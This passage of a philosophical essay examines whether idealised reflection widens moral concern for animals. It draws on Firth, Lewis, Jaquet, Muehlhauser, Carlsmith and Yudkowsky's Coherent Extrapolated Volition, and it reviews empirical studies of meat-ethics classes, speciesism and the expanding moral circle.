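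### Three accounts of reflection

Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), proposed that to call an act right is to say, roughly, that any ideal observer would approve of it. An ideal observer

- knows every fact that isn't itself an ethical fact;
- can imagine all these facts at once, as vividly as if he were perceiving them;
- is disinterested, so he doesn't favour any particular person or thing as such;
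- is dispassionate, so he has no emotions like jealousy or personal hatred;
- has consistent reactions;
- is normal in other respects.

Firth didn't think anyone like this exists. He also thought the answer would be the same whoever was asking, so unlike Carlsmith's subjectivists, he didn't make value relative to each person.

The observer would know everything happening in the suffocating fish and imagine it perfectly. Friendship with the woman couldn't be his reason for siding with her. But he might still prefer humans to fish in general, since being disinterested only stops him from favouring particular individuals. And if normal people care more about humans, an observer who is "normal in other respects" may do so too. Richard Brandt objected that two ideal observers could react differently to the same act. If one would condemn the woman and the other wouldn't, Firth's definition doesn't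 support calling her act wrong.

David Lewis, in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), relied on the reactions of people more like us. On his theory, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with it. To value something is to desire to desire it. An addict who craves a drug but wishes he didn't crave it desires the drug without valuing it.

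To apply Lewis's theory to the fish, we would ask whether the woman would *want to care* about its relief if she imagined its suffocation as fully as possible. She might feel nothing and still wish she were more compassionate. Unlike Firth, Lewis doesn't require her to be impartial, and he recognised that people might have different dispositions. If they do, the "we" in his theory refers to the speaker and people like her, so the fish's relief could be a value for Tomasik's group but not for the woman's.

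The third account describes a method philosophers already use, reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous. We start with our judgements about particular cases and general principles, find that some of them conflict, and revise them until they fit together. In *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, Jaquet applies this method to two common beliefs. One is that merely biological differences, such as skin colour or sex, don't affect how much someone's interests matter. The other is that human interests matter much more than the similar interests of other animals. He argues that these beliefs conflict, because species membership is the only difference that separates all humans from all other animals, and it is merely biological. We have to give up one, and we usually keep the one that seems more obvious.

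An equilibrium is *narrow* if it includes only moral beliefs, and *wide* if it also includes other beliefs, such as beliefs about why we find something obvious. Most moral epistemologists prefer the wide kind. An anti-realist can treat whatever survives this process as what matters relative to the person who went through it.

### How reflection changes the scope

Correcting factual mistakes can extend our concern or reduce it. Someone who won't boil a lobster because it screams may learn that lobsters have no vocal cords and that the noise is escaping air or steam. This removes one reason for concern, although the lobster may still be suffering. Appearances can also lead us to care too little. Muehlhauser (2017), in *2017 Report on Consciousness and Moral Patienthood*, describes a video of a crab that tears off its own claw. The crab looked so nonchalant that he at first felt it couldn't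 be conscious. But he knows very little about how a crab in agony would look, and it might look like that.

Vivid imagination matters because people can know a fact without responding to it. Tomasik observes on Reducing Suffering that our sympathy often fails when the victims are out of sight, when we read about them as a number, or when they are spiders or leeches. A shopper who knows that a shed holds twenty thousand hens might feel nothing until she imagines one of them trying to spread its wings. She would find it harder to imagine being a fish, and if she tried, she might just imagine herself drowning. So imagination could increase her concern for animals whose lives she can picture but have little effect on her concern for others.

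Removing inconsistency works differently because it adds no information. A man who would report his neighbour for keeping a dog in a crate all winter may buy pork from sows that live in crates. He could become consistent in either direction, as in the argument from species overlap, but most people would find it easier to start caring about the sows than to stop caring about the dog.

### Discounting attitudes with a suspect origin

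A person may also give up an attitude because of where it came from. Suppose you discovered that you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo only because somebody gave you a pill that causes this belief. Unless you had other evidence, you should stop being confident that he lost. Jaquet thinks the belief that humans matter more is in a similar position, and his argument has two premises.

1. Our attempt to reduce cognitive dissonance explains our speciesist belief.
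2. This attempt is an "off-track" process, which doesn't lead us towards the moral truth.
3. So our speciesist belief is unjustified.

Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort people feel when their behaviour conflicts with their beliefs. Most people who eat meat think it is wrong to harm animals unnecessarily, and at some level they also think that producing meat harms animals and that they don't need to eat it. They could resolve this conflict by giving up meat, but changing a belief is easier. In one experiment that Jaquet cites, people attributed fewer mental capacities to animals after eating beef than after eating nuts.

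Jaquet and Florian Cova ran three studies to test whether dissonance also makes people more speciesist. They first asked participants about their eating habits, so that meat eaters would have their own behaviour in mind. In the third study, one group then read an ethical argument against eating meat, and the other read about the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Both groups rated their agreement with statements such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals". In all three studies, meat eaters who had been reminded of the harm to animals gave more speciesist answers.

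In *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, Hill and Bertrand (2020) accept that dissonance strengthens the belief but doubt that it is the main cause. On a scale from 1 to 6, the comparison groups scored between about 3.6 and 3.8 and the reminded groups between about 3.8 and 4.2. The differences are modest, and the comparison groups already held fairly speciesist views without a reminder. Jaquet answers that meat eaters always feel some dissonance, so the comparison groups felt it too. He adds that the 81 vegetarians in the studies scored only around 2.

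Hill and Bertrand imagine a similar survey in the United States before the Civil War. Slave owners agree strongly with racist statements, especially after reading moral arguments against slavery, while people who own no slaves score 2 ("rather disagree"). This would suggest that owning slaves makes people more racist. But it wouldn't show that racism comes mainly from owning slaves, because someone who only "rather disagrees" that white people's interests should always come first is probably still racist. They also point out that most people don't eat dogs but still think dogs matter less than humans.

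Vegetarians' low scores don't prove that eating meat distorts our judgement, since people who already care about animals are more likely to give up meat. Jaquet has better evidence from a study in which researchers told participants how intelligent certain animals were. This affected how much moral standing participants gave to tapirs but not to pigs, which suggests that people ignore inconvenient information about animals they eat. But the study doesn't show that we would regard pigs as our equals if we had never eaten them.

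As Hill and Bertrand say, if something else also produces the belief, Jaquet needs to show that this other cause doesn't track the truth either. In a second paper, Jaquet suggests tribalism, our tendency to favour our own group, as another cause. Tribalism and dissonance together could explain much more than dissonance alone.

An anti-realist can't use either argument as it stands, because she doesn't think there is an independent moral truth for a process to track. She could instead ask whether the customer who buys bacon would disown his attitude if he learned what caused it, since debunking works on him only if he minds the explanation. He would probably be embarrassed to learn that he thinks less of pigs because he eats them. But he may not mind learning that his preference for humans comes from group loyalty, since his love for his family comes from something similar.

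### Muehlhauser's forecast

Muehlhauser calls his approach "an anti-realist kind of ideal advisor theory". When he judges that a fish is or isn't a moral patient, he is forecasting what he would value if he knew more and had more time to think. To make this concrete, he imagines a large population of copies of himself who learn many facts, consider many arguments, have various other experiences, and then collectively advise him on what to value.

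His "extreme effort" procedure for forecasting what the copies would say includes making predictions he can check, such as what he will think about a case in two months, because nobody can check the forecast itself. He has also practised probability calibration, which means learning to be right about 70% of the time when he is 70% confident. He treats his current intuitions as data that come partly from his principles and partly from error. For example, he doesn't endorse his hard-wired disgust at spiders, so he wouldn't let it count against them.

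He then asks how he might feel about a practice if he had grown up where it was common, or in another century, or with a greater tendency to depression. He considers intelligent beings on another planet who reason roughly as we do but whose species has far more offspring than ours. They might feel quite differently about the deaths of the young. He also looks at how he and other people have changed their values as they learned more. Human knowledge and the circle of human concern have grown together, but he considers this very weak evidence that his own circle would keep growing, because so much else changed at the same time.

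He admits that he rarely does all this, and that he used only a small part of the procedure for the judgements in his report. One of those judgements concerns a time he hurt his ankle playing sport and didn't notice the pain for about five seconds. He doubts that he cares about whatever his nervous system was doing during those seconds, and if that is all that ever happens in an injured fish, he is not sure that he cares about the fish either.

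Muehlhauser also changed his judgement about Phenumb, a character invented by Peter Carruthers who has conscious experiences and pursues goals but feels nothing when he achieves them or fails. Carruthers thinks we should obviously sympathise with Phenumb when his plans collapse. Muehlhauser at first agreed, but on reflection he leaned towards thinking that Phenumb's consciousness doesn't make him a moral patient if none of his experiences feel good or bad. Carruthers explains this reaction by arguing that we sympathise by imagining how someone feels, so our sympathy fails when there is no feeling to imagine. If he is right, Muehlhauser was misled by relying on vivid imagination, and an ideal advisor would have to correct for this.

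The procedure is useful because it makes a person look for evidence against her first reaction. But it can't show which of her intuitions are mistaken, and two careful forecasters could disagree about that. Muehlhauser doesn't expect all readers of his report to end up with the same values, even after sensible reflection.

### Whether one judge can compare every life

David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), and Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), question whether a fully informed judge is possible. They were discussing theories that say a life is good for you if you would want it after learning what every life open to you would be like.

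Reading about a life doesn't seem enough to know what it is like, so the judge would have to experience it. But some experiences prevent others. Sobel mentions an Amish woman who doesn't know what else the world has to offer. A judge who knows about the alternatives can't experience that life as she does. The judge could forget each life before starting the next and recover all the memories at the end, but Sobel sees no reason to expect sound judgement from someone who suddenly remembers thousands of incompatible lives.

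Rosati adds that what a life is like depends on who is living it. A timid person and a reckless one would experience the same year at sea very differently. To appreciate every life, the judge would need traits that no single person could combine. Even if such a judge existed, she might be so unlike you that it would be unclear why her preferences should decide what is good for you.

These difficulties seem greater when we apply the idea to the scope of moral concern, since the judge would have to know what it is like to be a carp. A carp doesn't compare its life with a human one, so the judge would have to stop comparing to experience what the carp does. But the judge may not need to know fully what it is like to be a fish to see that suffocation is bad for it. I can know that my neighbour wants his toothache to stop without knowing what it is like to be him. The objection counts against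 treating the judge as an authority on close comparisons, such as how many carp deaths are as bad as one human death.

### A slaughterhouse and a farm

Suppose Ines lives in a city and has never thought much about animals. Eventually, she will visit a slaughterhouse and spend a year with a family who eat only what they can grow, catch or kill. An idealising subjectivist says that how much animals matter, relative to Ines, depends on what she would care about after both experiences.

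If she visits the slaughterhouse first, she sees a worker fail to stun a pig properly, and she stops eating meat that week. She arrives at the farm already thinking of animals as victims. She asks to work in the vegetable garden, gets to know the hens, and is upset when the family kill one. When rats get into the grain store, she spends two days blocking the holes so that nobody will poison the rats. By the end of the year, she gives weight to the life of every animal on the farm, including the rats.

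If she goes to the farm first, she has no strong views when she arrives. By February the family need to eat the hens, and she learns to kill one quickly and is proud of doing it well. The rats ruin a third of the grain, and after a hungry month she puts down poison without hesitating. When she visits the slaughterhouse the following year, the badly stunned pig horrifies her, but the killing doesn't. She ends up caring about how people treat the animals they keep, but not about a hen losing its life, and not about rats at all.

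Both versions of Ines have been to the same places and know the same facts about pigs, hens and rats, and both can be consistent. Each can also give a debunking explanation of the other's view, like Jaquet's. The first thinks that hunger hardened the second, and the second thinks that a single terrible day stopped the first from seeing what farming was like. Neither accepts the explanation of her own view.

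So there may be no answer to whether rats matter relative to Ines until we specify the order in which she has the experiences. We could let her have them in both orders and then compare the results, but the comparison might depend on which result she remembered first.

### Choosing a way to reflect

Carlsmith argues that this problem is general. Different ways of idealising a person can give different answers, so somebody has to choose among them. He considers three ways to do so.

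One approach is to find a procedure that is best whatever the person happens to care about. Giving her all the information is the most promising candidate, because she would then have nothing more to learn about the world. But a being who knew everything would be nothing like her. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who prefers intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors to a field of happy puppies. The closest short answer to whether these patterns are conscious is "no". It isn't obvious that Carlsmith should sacrifice the puppies on this being's advice. Information also doesn't settle conflicts between two things that a person cares about for their own sake, and any further requirement, such as empathy or calm, seems to need a value judgement to support it.

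Another way is to use whichever procedure the person already favours. But Ines may not favour one, or may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about rats. Her favourite procedure could also be a bad one by her own standards. Someone might, for example, prefer to settle his values early and never read anything that could disturb them.

If we say instead that she should use the procedure she would choose *after* idealisation, we need to know which idealisation, which is the question we were trying to answer. It also isn't enough that someone who has gone through a procedure would endorse it. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. After finishing it, you would think it had helped you see the truth, but you might also think so if it had brainwashed you.

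Carlsmith concludes that we can treat our possible improved selves as advisers, but we still have to decide which of them to listen to, and that decision partly creates our values. But he allows that the different procedures may agree on a great deal. He thinks hardly any plausible version of himself would devote its life to eating bricks. Similarly, both versions of Ines object to the badly stunned pig, and probably to narrow crates, so she has good reason to oppose these before she settles anything about rats.

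The woman on the deck can use the remaining freedom to choose a procedure that preserves her indifference to fish. She might decline to read about fish or to look closely at one. But she wouldn't normally trust a judgement, such as one about which house to buy, if she could keep it only by avoiding information. If she makes an exception for fish, she has to explain it to herself. One of Street's coherent eccentrics would need no exception, because he could learn and imagine everything and still be indifferent.

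### Whose reflection counts

So far, each person has reflected for herself, but Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a collective version as a goal for a very powerful AI. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he suggested that the AI should carry out the wishes we would have if we knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer, and were closer to the people we think we should be. According to *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on the reference site Arbital, "we" means the people alive now, and the AI would act on their improved wishes to the extent that most of them would want the same things.

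The AI wouldn't try to work out what pigs want. It would protect them only if enough human beings would come to care about them, or about something else that required protecting them.

Yudkowsky has given several reasons for starting with existing humans and not a wider group, such as all mammals. We might be wrong that mammals deserve a say, and if we built the system to include them, we could never correct the mistake. If they do deserve one, he expects people to realise it on reflection, and the AI would then include them. Animals might also want terrible things once we had made them intelligent enough to have wishes about the world's future. And people who don't care about animals might think it unfair for the programmers to settle the matter in advance. Since many people could fight over who controls such a system, he wants a starting point that nobody has a strong reason to resist.

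Yudkowsky recognises that the first two reasons would equally support consulting only the programmers, who could also say that other people might have terrible wishes, and that they themselves would include everyone else if that was right. So his case for including all humans, rather than only the programmers, depends mostly on the last reason. But that reason gives humans a say largely because they can object and make trouble, which pigs can't do. This resembles Gauthier's view of morality and has the same difficulty with babies, who can't make trouble either but are included in Yudkowsky's starting set.

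Critics object that the exclusion is therefore already built in. If humans on reflection cared nothing for pigs, the AI would treat this as correct, however badly things went for the pigs. The reply that people would include animals if it was right to do so assumes that human reflection decides what is right, which someone speaking for the pigs would dispute. Similarly, if only men voted on whether women should vote, the result wouldn't be fair just because the men had thought about it carefully.

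The comparison with voting is imperfect because women can say what they want, while pigs can't have views about how to improve their own values. Yudkowsky's formula refers to the people we *wish* we were, and a pig presumably has no wishes about what kind of pig to be. If we gave a pig human intelligence to consult it, we would be consulting a new creature whose advice might be useless to ordinary pigs. For similar reasons, Carlsmith doubts that you should ask an all-knowing version of your dog whether to have the dog put down.

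We could instead require the AI to give weight to animals' welfare without asking what the animals would wish. This would protect pigs even if people never came to care about them. It would also impose a moral view that people might reject on reflection, and someone who thinks that only humans matter would ask why his view didn't get the same protection. An anti-realist can still support the requirement because she cares about pigs and doesn't want their treatment to depend on what other people would conclude on reflection. Tomasik might support it for this reason.

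She has some reason to worry about that. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of Yudkowsky's proposal, rejects the hope that the procedure would take care of wild-animal suffering, partly because anyone is very unlikely to ever carry it out. A commenter in an online debate, *animal welfare concerns are dominated by post asi futures*, doubts that extrapolating human preferences leads to a single privileged result, and asks how anyone can be confident that no one would still want to keep parts of nature as they are. Someone might know exactly how many animals starve or die of parasites in a forest and still want it left alone.

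Tomasik later wrote that he still felt apprehensive about the conclusions such a procedure might reach, but that cooperating with others means not getting everything you want. Accepting a compromise is sensible for someone who might otherwise get nothing, but the pigs have no part in making it.

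## What happens to people's concern when they reflect

Tomasik would have less reason to worry about human reflection if it reliably led people to care about more beings. Nobody can test idealised reflection on a person, but researchers have tracked what students buy for lunch after spending an hour thinking about meat.

### An hour on the ethics of meat

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel had reason to expect that reflection would do little to change people's behavior. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* describes a survey that compared ethics professors, who reflect on right and wrong for a living, with other philosophers and with professors in other fields. Almost 60% of the ethicists thought it was wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with just under 45% of the other philosophers and about 20% of the professors in other fields. The three groups differed much less in what they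 ate.

When Schwitzgebel ran an experiment with Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer, he predicted that a class on meat would have no detectable effect on what students bought, while the other two expected students to buy substantially less meat. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) reports the result for 1,143 students in four large introductory philosophy courses at the University of California, Riverside.

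For one week in 2017, about half of the students studied the ethics of eating meat and the rest studied charitable giving. The meat group read a ten-page article by James Rachels, who argues that enjoying the taste of meat doesn't justify the suffering that factory farms cause. They then discussed it for 50 minutes with a teaching assistant and could watch an 11-minute film with footage from farms. The charity group read an article in which Singer argues against spending money on luxuries when it could save lives.

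The researchers later obtained 13,642 receipts for food that 495 of the students had bought with their student cards. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks. The share of these purchases that contained meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group.

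Schwitzgebel's prediction was wrong, but the researchers could identify only one student who seemed to have become a vegetarian. The drop came mostly from many students buying slightly less meat, and it showed no sign of fading over several weeks.

A second measure, based on $10 vouchers the students received for a campus restaurant, showed no difference between the groups. Only a third of the students used a voucher, and in each group 10% of those students chose a vegetarian or vegan meal. This is only weak evidence against the result from the receipts, because so few students used vouchers that the researchers couldn't rule out a difference of about six percentage points, which is close to the drop they found elsewhere.

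A more serious worry is that the students may have been copying someone they liked, since the teaching assistants chose which topic to teach and all of those who chose meat were vegetarians. A follow-up, *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2023), used mostly non-vegetarian assistants. All 730 students read Rachels, and about half also saw the film in class. The study compared their purchases with those of 226 students who weren't taking the courses.

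| Group | Purchases with meat, before and after | Purchases of $4.99 or more with meat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 2017, meat ethics | 28%, 25% | 52%, 45% |
| 2017, charity | 28%, 29% | 52%, 52% |
| 2019, meat ethics with film | 30%, 21% | 51%, 37% |
| 2019, meat ethics without film | 30%, 25% | 50%, 47% |
| 2019, not in the courses | 31%, 30% | 52%, 53% |

Students with non-vegetarian assistants cut back about as much as students with vegetarian ones. The share of students who agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical also rose, from 37% before the class to 54% afterwards. Students who didn't see the film changed their opinions at least as much as those who did.

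The evidence that reading and discussion alone changed what people bought is weaker. Without the film, the drop in all purchases was barely statistically significant, and the drop in larger purchases wasn't significant. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students in the courses, far fewer than they had expected, and the pandemic ended their plan to look for effects after a year or more.

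### Eating less meat without caring more

These students may have found Rachels's argument convincing, but they could also have been upset by the footage or influenced by their classmates. At the end of each meeting in 2019, the assistant invited students to pledge anonymously to avoid factory-farmed meat for 24 hours, then left the room. Overall, 39% pledged. In one group 1 of 19 students pledged, and in another 11 of 14 did. One assistant reported that a student stood up and announced they would pledge, which seemed to encourage others. Since everyone was assigned the same article, the article can't explain why the groups differed so much.

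The students' opinions also predicted their purchases poorly. After the 2019 class, 20% of purchases by students who thought eating factory-farmed meat was unethical contained meat, compared with 26% of purchases by those who didn't. A student can care about animals without acting on it, like the farmer who still feels terrible about his pigs but stops calling the vet, or eat fewer animals for reasons other than concern for them.

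The longest study illustrates this second possibility. Jalil, Tasoff and Vargas Bustamante (2023), in *Low-cost climate-change informational intervention reduces meat consumption among students for 3 years*, followed 213 students at Occidental College in Los Angeles, who bought an average of 485 meals each. About half had heard a 50-minute talk. Over three years, the talk reduced their probability of choosing a meal with meat by 5.6 percentage points, relative to students who hadn't heard it.

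Accounts differ on how well the effect lasted in the first year. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say an earlier paper from the same project showed that meat purchases had returned to roughly their old level by the end of the year. The Vegan Society's *Research briefing* on that paper says the effect weakened but was still statistically significant. The three-year result suggests that one lesson can have a lasting effect, although only 145 of the students bought meals on campus in all three years.

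But the talk was about climate change and health. A student who eats less chicken for those reasons may not care about chickens any more than she did before.

Hankins, Balhatchet and colleagues (2025), in *Educational Presentations Reduce Meat Consumption Across Two Universities*, compared the two kinds of appeal directly. They showed 102 students at Cambridge one of three videos, about the ethics of animal farming, its effects on the environment, or renewable energy. The students then chose a meal for a formal dinner. About 20% of those who saw either video about farming chose the plant-based meal, and nobody in the renewable energy group did. Neither farming video had a statistically significant effect by itself, though the environmental one came closer. The study was small and covered only one dinner, so it doesn't show that appeals to ethics fail.

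Other results are less encouraging. In three randomised experiments, Mathur, Peacock and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness of a theory-informed documentary to reduce consumption of meat*, found that even very large changes in what people intended to eat didn't change what they ate. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem*, a summary of a meta-analysis of the most rigorous trials, concludes that no approach or message is well validated. It adds that people seem more willing to give up red and processed meat, which could be worse for animals if they eat more chicken and fish instead. Reinstein, Capitán and Jan (2025), in *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, report that two reviewers of the meta-analysis were critical of it overall and wanted a more systematic approach.

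Moral argument may even have the opposite of its intended effect. In the 2017 study, the students who had read Singer's case against luxury spending were less likely than the meat group to say they planned to avoid spending a lot on luxuries. Schwitzgebel and colleagues suggest the students may have reacted against the challenge or understood more vividly how much they would have to give up. Somebody who reflects on what she would have to give up to care about pigs might respond the same way.

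### Where people draw the line

Psychologists have also asked people about their concern directly, instead of inferring it from eating habits. In *The Moral Standing of Animals*, Lucius Caviola, Jim Everett and Nadira Faber (2019) developed a questionnaire that measures speciesism as an attitude. People rate their agreement with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." Scores varied widely between people but changed little when the same people answered again four weeks later. The scores also helped predict whether people would donate to help animals and what food they chose.

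People who scored high on speciesism also tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia. This correlation doesn't show that speciesism is a prejudice of the same kind. Someone who thinks that humans matter more may have a good reason, even if many people who agree with her do not.

Children seem to favor humans over animals less strongly than adults do. In *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, Matti Wilks and colleagues (2021) asked 622 people, adults and children aged five to nine, whom to save from disasters that threatened both humans and animals. Almost all the adults would save one human rather than 100 dogs or 100 pigs. Many of the children valued a dog's life as much as a human's, and most would save ten pigs rather than one human.

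These results count against the idea that concern simply widens as people learn more, because the adults know more than the children. Wilks and colleagues think the adults' view is probably socially acquired. That wouldn't discredit it, since children also have to learn from other people that slavery is wrong. But it suggests that the preference for humans, at least in its extreme form, isn't just a fixed part of human nature. The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show whether the adults reached this view by reflecting or absorbed it without thinking.

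In *Moral Expansiveness* (2016), Charlie Crimston and colleagues tried to measure the whole scope of a person's concern. They asked people to place 30 entities, including relatives, foreigners, chickens, trees and murderers, in the inner circle, outer circle or fringes of their concern, or outside it. Each entity adds 0 to 3 points to a person's score, so the maximum is 90. People with higher scores were more willing to make sacrifices for others.

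The total doesn't show which beings someone cares about. Someone who puts a chicken in the inner circle and a redwood outside gets three points for the two, as does someone who does the reverse. So if reflection led someone to stop caring about redwoods for their own sake and start caring about chickens, her score might not change.

In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ali Ladak and colleagues (2025) asked 975 people to rate 26 entities, including artificial systems and animals, on the same scales. Participants thought ChatGPT was about as capable of feeling pleasure and pain as a rock. They rated artificial systems somewhat higher on planning and acting, between inanimate objects and ants. They also rated the moral importance of how we treat these systems higher than the systems' capacity to feel. So people may not rely only on sentience when they decide how to treat something, whatever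 they would say on reflection.

### Whether the circle has expanded

Centuries of argument might change people's concern more than an hour in a classroom does. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer claims that reasoning tends to widen moral concern. He thinks that evolution first gave us concern for our relatives and for people who return favours. But people who live together have to justify themselves to one another, and "it's good for me" won't persuade anyone else. I need a reason that others could accept, which means treating my interests as no more important than theirs. Once I see myself as one person among many in my tribe, I can also see my tribe as one among many, and I may find it hard to say why concern should stop at its border. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because it may take people further than they meant to go.

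This would explain, for example, why people came to condemn slavery. It explains less well why anyone would start to care about pigs, since pigs never ask for a justification. Singer can reply that people who are in the habit of reasoning impartially will do so even where nobody demands it. Some people do, but the woman on the deck could justify her actions to other humans all her life without feeling any pressure to justify them to a fish.

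The essayist Gwern argues in *The Narrowing Circle* that the historical trend is partly an illusion, because we count the beings people have started to care about and overlook those they have stopped caring about. The ancient Greeks, for example, took their gods' wishes seriously. In a story Gwern describes, the god Pan complains to a messenger that the messenger's city has neglected his sacrifices, and the legislature listens respectfully and makes amends. Today, a builder in Iceland may have to wait while someone moves the elves believed to live on the site, but people laugh about it and the building goes ahead.

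Some animals have lost protection too. Many societies treated snakes as sacred, and medieval courts tried rats and insects and sometimes acquitted them. Gwern also mentions our ancestors, whose graves we neglect. Attitudes toward abortion and infanticide have gone back and forth without a clear trend.

The obvious reply is that people stopped believing in Pan, rather than stopped caring about him. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis's similar point about witches, that we wouldn't call a man humane for no longer setting mousetraps if he had stopped because he believed there were no mice in the house. This reply seems right about Pan, but it also implies that some of Singer's examples don't show values expanding. If a woman who always cared about whatever could feel pain starts to care about fish because she learns that they can feel it, her values haven't expanded, and she has only discovered more beings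 to which they apply.

Gwern thinks changed beliefs are only part of the explanation, because even people who say they believe in gods and sacred places now put commercial interests first. Our neglect of our ancestors is also harder to explain this way than our neglect of Pan, since nobody doubts that our ancestors existed. We may ignore their wishes because we think nothing can be good or bad for the dead, but philosophers still dispute that, and archaeological evidence can't settle it.

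*The moral circle is not a circle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on Gwern to argue that concern doesn't spread evenly outwards from oneself. People neglect farmed animals partly because they eat them, and wild animals partly because they think whatever is natural is fine. Someone could overcome one of these obstacles and not the other. A commenter replies that Gwern's examples, such as gods and sacred animals, are irrelevant because the circle that matters is concern for sentient beings, and people didn't revere these things for their sentience.

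That is a reasonable way to define the circle if we already think sentience is what matters. But then we can't use the circle's growth as evidence for that view, because we have left out the cases that point the other way. A person devoted to her ancestors could choose a different measure and conclude that moral concern shrank over the same centuries.

Even if we count only sentient beings, people's behaviour doesn't match their attitudes. More people may now say that animals matter, but we farm about 70 billion of them a year, most in factory farms. I think many people now care about more of humanity than their ancestors did, but it is much less clear that they treat pigs any better.

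### When a change is an improvement

Suppose students read an article by Carruthers arguing that we owe animals nothing, discuss it with a teaching assistant who hunts, and then buy more meat for the rest of the term. Few people who care about pigs would take this as evidence that pigs matter less, and by the same standard, the drop in meat purchases at Riverside isn't evidence that pigs matter more. Schwitzgebel and his colleagues chose the topic partly because most philosophers who write about it think typical North Americans should eat less factory-farmed meat. That agreement gives them a reason to welcome the result, but the result doesn't strengthen it.

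A realist will say the students improved if they moved closer to the moral truth. As with Jaquet's debunking argument, an anti-realist has to ask whether each student would disown the change if she knew what had caused it. If she learned that she had pledged mainly because the person beside her stood up, she might decide that the pledge was no evidence of what she valued. If she had cut back because she learned how farmers keep sows, she would probably stand by her decision.

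The Riverside students' opinions changed even without the film, and they bought less meat even when their assistants ate it, so shock and imitation of the assistants are probably not the whole explanation. The students read only one side, though their assistants raised objections in the discussion. They also had just 50 minutes, and many had probably heard some of the arguments before. A further experiment could give students the best articles on both sides, in different orders, and test whether they reach the same conclusions.

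We also can't tell much about any particular person from an average. After the class in 2019, 46% of the students still didn't agree that it is unethical to eat factory-farmed meat. Some of them might have changed their minds with more time or a better argument. Others may have fully understood Rachels but not cared, like the woman on the deck.
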